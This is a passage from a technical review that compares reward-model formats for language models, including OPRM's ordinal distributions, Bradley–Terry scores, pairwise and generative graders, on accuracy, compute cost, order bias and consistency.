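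The penalty's effect depends on the choice of u. The last column in the table is the lower semi-deviation, which counts only scores s below the expected score μ. It is the square root of the average of max(μ − s, 0)².

| Distribution | Expected score | Variance | Entropy | Lower semi-deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half on 4, half on 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Half on 1, half on 9 | 5 | 16 | 0.69 | 2.83 |

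Entropy ignores the distance between levels, so it penalises a harmless even split between 4 and 6 as much as an even split between 1 and 9. Variance penalises the wider split more, but it also lowers the score for a chance of an excellent response. With λ = 0.3, a response with an even chance of being a 1 or a 9 scores 5 − 4.8 = 0.2. A response that is certain to be a 1 scores 1 and ranks higher, although the first response can't be worse and could be a 9. Subtracting the lower semi-deviation instead gives the first response 2.17, which ranks it above the certain 1.

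Wang, Zhang and Choi tested a score of this last kind with their untrained judges. On the nine-level scale, it raised RewardBench accuracy from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. On MT-Bench, accuracy rose 0.2 points for GPT-4o and fell 0.1 for Llama. With 99 levels, the changes ranged from −0.2 to +0.4 points. Caution about uncertain responses therefore barely changed how accurately the judges ranked pairs in these tests.

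The penalty proposed for OPRM seems to be untested. Related methods have worked best where a bad outcome is especially serious, as when Siththaranjan and colleagues used a pessimistic quantile to avoid harmful responses. Lou and colleagues also got better policies by penalising uncertain rewards from URM. But preference pairs don't determine how wide OPRM's distributions should be, so a developer would have to check the widths against repeated ratings before choosing λ. Otherwise, the penalty might lower a response's score because of a width that arose by chance in training.

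### The case for using levels anyway

Cutting a scale into levels can make a number easier to learn. The best-known evidence comes from value learning, where a network predicts the total future reward an agent can expect in a task. Engineers traditionally train these networks by squared-error regression. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (*Stop Regressing*, 2024) instead divided the range of possible values into bins, trained the network as a classifier and used the average of the bins, weighted by their predicted probabilities, as its prediction. This improved results on Atari games, robotic manipulation and chess, particularly with larger networks.

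Using bins doesn't have to reduce precision. A target of 6.3 can become 70% on a bin at 6 and 30% on a bin at 7, which averages exactly 6.3. Farebrother and colleagues got their best results by spreading each target over several neighbouring bins with a bell curve.

One likely advantage of training on bins with cross-entropy is robustness to bad targets. With squared error, the gradient with respect to the prediction r is 2(r − s), where s is the target, so a target 100 away from the prediction produces a gradient 100 times as large as a target 1 away. With cross-entropy, the gradient for each bin's logit is the predicted probability minus the target probability, which always lies between −1 and 1.

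Reward models may benefit less. In value learning, the targets are partly the network's own earlier predictions, so they are noisy and keep changing. Human ratings are also noisy, but they stay fixed and their errors can't exceed the length of the scale. OPRM's classifier controls don't test this, because they were trained on three coarse labels rather than numeric ratings.

Reading the levels from existing tokens may also help a model keep abilities it had before training. In the image experiments, the model that used the probability of "Yes" predicted preferences slightly less well, but it kept much more of its ability to count objects and recognise how they are arranged. Su and colleagues think this is because training went through the model's existing output. OPRM also keeps the original output layer, so it might preserve more of the language model's knowledge than training with a new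 numerical layer would. Testing both versions on factual questions after training would show whether it does.

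## How the formats compare in accuracy, cost and consistency

A distribution over quality levels ranks responses slightly more accurately than a single score when the base model and training data are the same. The larger gaps in published comparisons arise mostly because the models also differ in base model, training data and computation per judgment.

### The same base model with two losses

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* includes an ablation comparing Qwen2.5-32B trained with OPRM's loss to the same model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. The Bradley–Terry version was 1.1 to 2.1 points less accurate across the benchmarks. Sampling error is about half a point on RewardBench and on PPE Preference, so the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain a drop on every benchmark. A second training run could still change the result, and the paper gives only one accuracy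 per model.

The ablation comparing OPRM with a Bradley–Terry model probably changed more than the loss. The Bradley–Terry model gives scores such as −2.70, so it must have a separate numerical output, whereas OPRM calculates its score from the probabilities the language model assigns to digits. Part of OPRM's gain may therefore come from keeping the language model's original output layer. A third model, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on OPRM's expected score, could separate the two effects. The limited range of that score would not be a problem, because expected scores can differ by up to 8, which allows a predicted preference of 99.97%.

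The role-play experiment also compares the two losses on one base model, Qwen2.5-7B. With general pairs added to the training data, OPRM scored 1.8 points higher overall than plain Bradley–Terry. It led by only 0.6 points on pairwise accuracy (74.4% to 73.8%) but by 2.9 points on how often the top-scoring response was good (54.1% to 51.2%). The second lead would make OPRM suited to best-of-N, but it is uncertain with only 500 test questions. PURM, which predicts a mean and a spread, beat a Bradley–Terry model by a similar margin, 1.3 points, on RewardBench.

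### Where the larger gains come from

In its abstract, the OPRM paper claims an improvement of 2.9 to 7.4 points over earlier reward models. The range comes from comparing the 32-billion-parameter OPRM, which averages 74.2%, with GPT-4o (71.3%) and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (66.8%). GPT-4o is a general-purpose model acting as a judge. Skywork's model is a scalar reward model built on a different base model from OPRM's, and OPRM's training data includes Skywork's 80,000 pairs plus about 50,000 other examples.

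The ablation gives a rough idea of how much of each gap comes from the format. If the Bradley–Terry version scores 1.1 to 2.1 points below OPRM on every benchmark, it averages between 72.1% and 73.1%. An ordinary scalar model with OPRM's base model and training data would therefore also beat GPT-4o, by about 1 to 2 points, and Skywork's model, by 5 to 6. Surprisingly, the 32-billion-parameter OPRM beats the 72-billion-parameter one, which the paper attributes to how well Qwen2.5-32B judges responses before any training.

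The other rows in the comparison come from Liu and colleagues, who built several kinds of reward model from Gemma-2-27B for their work on DeepSeek-GRM.

| Model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPRM-32B, pairs only | 91.3 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 75.6 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek's Bradley–Terry model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
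| DeepSeek's version of PairRM | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 |
| CLoud | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one greedy grade | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |

DeepSeek's Bradley–Terry model beats OPRM on both halves of PPE, although its lead on PPE Correctness is too small to be meaningful. On PPE Preference, which consists of real users' votes, every model in the table beats OPRM-32B. Even the best OPRM, with 72 billion parameters and quality labels, reaches only 65.3%.

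The harmlessness half of RMB accounts for about three quarters of OPRM's 5.6-point lead in the overall average. On those pairs, OPRM picked the safer response 82.0% of the time, while DeepSeek's Bradley–Terry model did so 51.0% of the time, which is close to chance. The Bradley–Terry model was slightly ahead on helpfulness pairs, at 83.0% to 82.1%.

The Bradley–Terry format can't be the reason for this weakness. In the OPRM ablation, the Bradley–Terry version lost at most 2.1 points on any benchmark, so it scored at least 73.5% on RMB. DeepSeek's model has the same kind of output and the same loss function but scored 57.9%. Differences in safety data or in the base model are a more likely cause.

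The RewardBench figures also seem to contain an error. In the OPRM paper's detailed results, the four category scores average 87.1% for DeepSeek's Bradley–Terry model and 81.7% for its PairRM. The overall scores are the other way round, so either the overall scores or the category scores have been switched between the two models. If the category scores are right, the Bradley–Terry model's average over the four benchmarks rises from 68.6% to 70.0%, just above DeepSeek-GRM's.

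### Graders that get more time

For DeepSeek-GRM, the OPRM paper includes only the single greedy grade, which OPRM-32B beats by 4.3 points. OPRM-32B's lead is 3.2 points over DeepSeek-GRM with 32 votes, and 1.4 points when DeepSeek-GRM also uses the meta reward model. The 14-billion-parameter OPRM, at 72.6%, scores slightly lower than DeepSeek-GRM with both additions.

The single-grade results are relevant to a developer who can run only one quick judgment per response, although a single grade still requires a written critique, which OPRM doesn't need. Someone who wants the best accuracy and has computing power to spare will find the voting results more relevant. OPRM produces the same distribution every time, so it cannot gain from repeated sampling.

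Newer generative graders do much better than OPRM on questions with checkable answers. The table combines OPRM's results with those that Song and colleagues report for models built on Qwen3-32B. Both papers report 59.8% for DeepSeek-GRM on PPE Correctness, so they seem to measure it the same way.

| Model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPRM-32B, pairs only | 91.3 | 63.9 | 66.1 |
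| Qwen3-32B, prompted to grade | 85.2 | 60.4 | 67.9 |
| IRPM-32B, one grade | 87.3 | 64.3 | 70.0 |
| IRPM-32B, average of eight grades | 91.2 | 66.1 | 77.3 |

Qwen3-32B, which was not trained as a reward model, beats OPRM on PPE Correctness. It is newer than OPRM's base model and can reason at length before it grades, whereas OPRM has to judge a proof or a program without writing out any reasoning. These results don't show how well OPRM's method would work with Qwen3 as its base.

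### Four judges trained on the same pairs

Song and colleagues also trained different kinds of reward model from Qwen3-32B on the same 21,000 preference pairs, providing one of the few direct comparisons between scalar and generative formats.

| Format | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, squared error | 70.7 | 67.1 | 68.9 |
| Scalar, Bradley–Terry | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.6 |
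| Generative, pairwise | 84.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |
| Generative, pointwise (IRPM) | 79.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |

The two generative graders score 5 to 6 points higher than the Bradley–Terry model, a much larger gap than the one between OPRM and Bradley–Terry. Pairwise input helps on RM-Bench, where the wrong response differs from the correct one in a subtle detail that is easier to spot side by side. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so IRPM's 3.5-point lead there could be due to chance.

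The squared-error result is weak evidence about regression on ratings, because the training data records the strength of preferences rather than a rating for each response.

The experiment did not include a model that outputs a distribution over quality levels. Training OPRM on these 21,000 pairs with the same base model would test that format directly. If it scored close to 72%, most of the generative graders' advantage would come from written reasoning. A score close to 77% would mean developers could get about the same accuracy without paying to generate critiques.

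### What trained policies show

A reward model's benchmark accuracy is only indirect evidence of how well it works in reinforcement learning, and some formats have more direct evidence than others. Developers have long trained policies with Bradley–Terry scores. Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with IRPM's written grades, which raised its accuracy from 53.3% to 65.0% on MMLU-Pro and from 31.3% to 44.9% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Training with known correct answers gave similar results, 66.6% and 43.4%.

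Written grades have also worked for images. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a grader that writes a checklist for each image, answers yes or no to each item and then gives a grade. Reinforcement learning with these grades improved several image generators.

The OPRM paper argues that pushing chosen and rejected responses apart creates a steep reward landscape that helps reinforcement learning, but it doesn't train a policy to test this. GRPO's normalisation would also cancel the extra steepness. The closest direct evidence comes from the policy trained with URM's bell curves.

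The accuracy results for OPRM also come from its developers and don't include RewardBench 2, RM-Bench or JudgeBench. Other researchers could run these tests, since the weights are on Hugging Face under a permissive licence. But the model's page there, ritzzai's *OPRM-32B*, has no description or instructions, and a stored copy shows only five downloads in a month.

### How many times the model has to run

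The number of responses in a set affects cost far more when the reward model compares them in pairs.

| Method | Runs for N responses | N = 8 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response at a time | N | 8 | 32 |
| Every pair, one order | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 496 |
| Every pair, both orders | N(N − 1) | 56 | 992 |
| Each response against one member of the set | N − 1 | 7 | 31 |
| Whole list at once | 1 | 1 | 1 |

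A pairwise judge can find the best of N responses in N − 1 comparisons by running a knockout tournament. But reinforcement learning needs a reward for every response, and sorting the whole set takes roughly N log₂ N comparisons, or 24 for eight responses. BRPO instead compares each response with one randomly chosen member of the group. Song and colleagues point out that its developers did not measure how much accuracy this shortcut loses.

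A judge that reads all the responses together needs only one run. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that takes a grading principle, a prompt and a set of responses. The model writes out its reasoning, a score for each response and a ranking from best to worst. A developer can change the principle, for example from favoring detailed answers to favoring short ones, without retraining the model.

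One run can still take a lot of compute because its input is longer. Suppose the instructions and prompt take up 300 tokens and each of eight responses takes up 500. A pointwise model processes 8 × 800 = 6,400 tokens, a pairwise model comparing all 28 pairs processes 28 × 1,300 = 36,400, and a list judge processes 4,300. The pointwise total also falls to 4,300 if the serving software processes the shared 300 tokens only once. OPRM's prompt allows this because its criteria and the user's prompt come before the response.

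Scalar models and OPRM finish once they have processed the input, while generative graders must also write critiques. IRPM therefore took longer per policy training step than the Bradley–Terry model, although both judge each response separately.

Training a reward model to write critiques also takes more compute. Song and colleagues used 656 GPU-hours to train IRPM-32B on 21,000 pairs. OPRM-32B took 6.9 hours on 32 GPUs, or about 221 GPU-hours, apparently for all 130,000 of its examples. IRPM-32B therefore used much more GPU time per example, although the exact ratio means little because the two groups used different hardware.

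### Why OPRM ran faster than a scalar model

The OPRM paper also timed OPRM against a Bradley–Terry model with the same 32-billion-parameter base, averaging three runs of each.

| Model | Training, 32 GPUs | Inference, 4 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 7.3 hours | 5.5 minutes |
| OPRM | 6.9 hours | 2.1 minutes |

The training times differ by about 5%, so OPRM's loss doesn't noticeably slow training. The 2.6-fold difference in inference time is harder to explain by the amount of computation. Both models process the same text with nearly the same network. OPRM's output layer is actually larger, because it computes a logit for each of roughly 150,000 tokens instead of a single number, but it still accounts for a tiny share of the total computation.

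The paper attributes OPRM's speed to software. OPRM keeps the normal output layer of a language model, so it runs without changes on optimised serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang, while the Bradley–Terry model's extra output layer can require custom code. This helps developers whose software only supports ordinary language models, but on equally well-optimised software the two models should take about the same time.

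### Verdicts that depend on the order

Pairwise judges often change their verdict when the two responses swap places, which can't happen with pointwise scores. J1's 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge did so on 36.8% of pairs, and its 70-billion-parameter judge did so on 21.9%.

These reversals make accuracy figures hard to compare. The larger judge scores 61.2% when a verdict must be correct in both orders to count, but 72.6% when its accuracy is averaged over the two orders.

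The comparison table of Song and colleagues probably mixes these two measures. It lists pairwise judges with 8 billion parameters at 30.2% and 42.0% on JudgeBench, below the 50% expected from guessing. These scores make sense if the benchmark required a correct verdict in both orders, because a judge that guesses separately in each order is right both times in only 25% of cases. Pointwise graders don't have to meet this requirement. If Song and colleagues applied the same rule to their own pairwise grader, it would also help explain why IRPM beat that grader on JudgeBench but not on RM-Bench.

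If a pairwise model outputs a probability, averaging over both orders of the responses can correct for a simple position bias. Suppose the model's log-odds for the better response are s + b when that response comes first and s - b when it comes second. With s = 0.5 and b = 1, the model gives the better response an 82% chance of winning in first place and a 38% chance in second. The two verdicts conflict, but their average is 60%, which still favours the better response. With this kind of bias, the average is above 50% whenever s is positive, however large b is. A model that outputs only "A" or "B" would give the developer one vote for each response.

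### Preferences that go round in a circle

Even a judge with no circular preferences of its own can give circular verdicts by making mistakes. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and the judge gets each pair wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The verdicts form a circle either if only the comparison of A and C is wrong, or if only that one is right:

P(circle) = (1 − e)² · e + e² · (1 − e) = e(1 − e)

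If a pairwise judge gets 10% of comparisons wrong and its mistakes are independent, 9% of sets of three responses would be circular, meaning that the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Eight responses contain 56 sets of three, so a developer should expect about five circular sets per prompt. At an error rate of 28%, close to that of J1's larger pairwise judge on PPE Correctness, 20% of the sets would be circular. Real mistakes aren't independent, so a measured rate could be higher or lower.

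Counting each response's wins still gives a ranking when the preferences form a circle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), but the responses in the circle may tie. A knockout tournament doesn't detect the circle, because it always skips at least one of the comparisons needed to reveal it.

### Grades that change from one run to the next

Liu and colleagues' results show how much accuracy a grader loses when its written grades vary between runs. The figures are averages over the four benchmarks in the OPRM comparison.

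| Grader | Greedy grade | One random sample | Eight votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 67.8 | 67.0 | 67.6 |
| CLoud | 68.7 | 68.5 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM after imitation | 68.8 | 67.8 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM after both stages | 69.9 | 67.9 | 70.6 |

The fully trained DeepSeek-GRM loses 2 points when it samples one grade at random, more than any other grader in the table, and it also gains the most from voting.

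Averaging several sampled grades also reduces ties. Song and colleagues found that IRPM gave both responses the same grade in 8.2% of pairs. Averaging two grades reduced this to 2.3%, and averaging eight reduced it to 0.47%.

A list judge's score for a response can change when the other responses in the list change. DeepSeek-GRM also reads several responses together, and Liu and colleagues shuffle them before each sample so that the votes don't all share the same position bias. A list judge can also score A above B but rank B first, or leave a response out. Yu and colleagues include checks for both faults in RewardAnything's training reward.

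Grades can also drift during training. When Bai and colleagues rewarded their image grader with Bradley–Terry probabilities, the preferred images' grades kept rising and the others kept falling. They wanted to preserve fine differences between good images, so, like IRPM, they gave a fixed reward once a grade was far enough from the other image's average grade. The OPRM paper presents a wide gap between good and bad responses as an advantage of region flooding. A wide gap makes sense for a developer who only needs to accept or reject responses, but less for one who has to choose among several good ones.

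### The formats side by side

In the table, a "short run" means the model reads its input without writing any text. The row on graded comparisons covers methods such as Afsharrad and colleagues' ordered logit, which learns the boundaries between the labels.

| Format | Labels needed | What the labels determine | Cost for N responses | Main weakness | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley–Terry | Preference pairs | Score gaps within a prompt, if the model holds | N short runs | No acceptance threshold | Best-of-N and reinforcement learning |
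| Scalar, graded comparisons | Pairs with preference strength | Score gaps and the boundaries between labels, up to a choice of scale | N short runs | Assumes "much better" means the same gap for every prompt | Best-of-N; reinforcement learning is less tested |
| Scalar, regression on ratings | Numeric ratings | Score levels on the raters' scale | N short runs | Copies differences in how raters treat prompts | Threshold filtering |
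| Pairwise judge | Preference pairs, or none if prompted | Which of two responses is preferred | Up to N(N − 1) runs, often with critiques | Order effects and circular preferences | Choosing between a few responses |
| Written grade for one response | None, pairs or ratings | With pairs, only the order within a prompt | N runs with critiques | Slow, with ties and random variation | Best-of-N on reasoning tasks; reinforcement learning if the budget allows |
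| Written grades for a list | Rankings or scored lists | Order within the list, and score levels if the lists have scores | One long run with a critique | Scores depend on the other responses | Ranking a small set |
| Level distribution, pairs only | Preference pairs | The chance that one response beats another, but not the level or shape of either distribution | N short runs | Width and peaks may be accidental | Best-of-N |
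| Level distribution, quality labels added | Pairs labelled good, normal or bad | Broad quality region and order within a prompt | N short runs | Depends on the labellers' standards | Threshold filtering in the labelled domain, after a check on new data |
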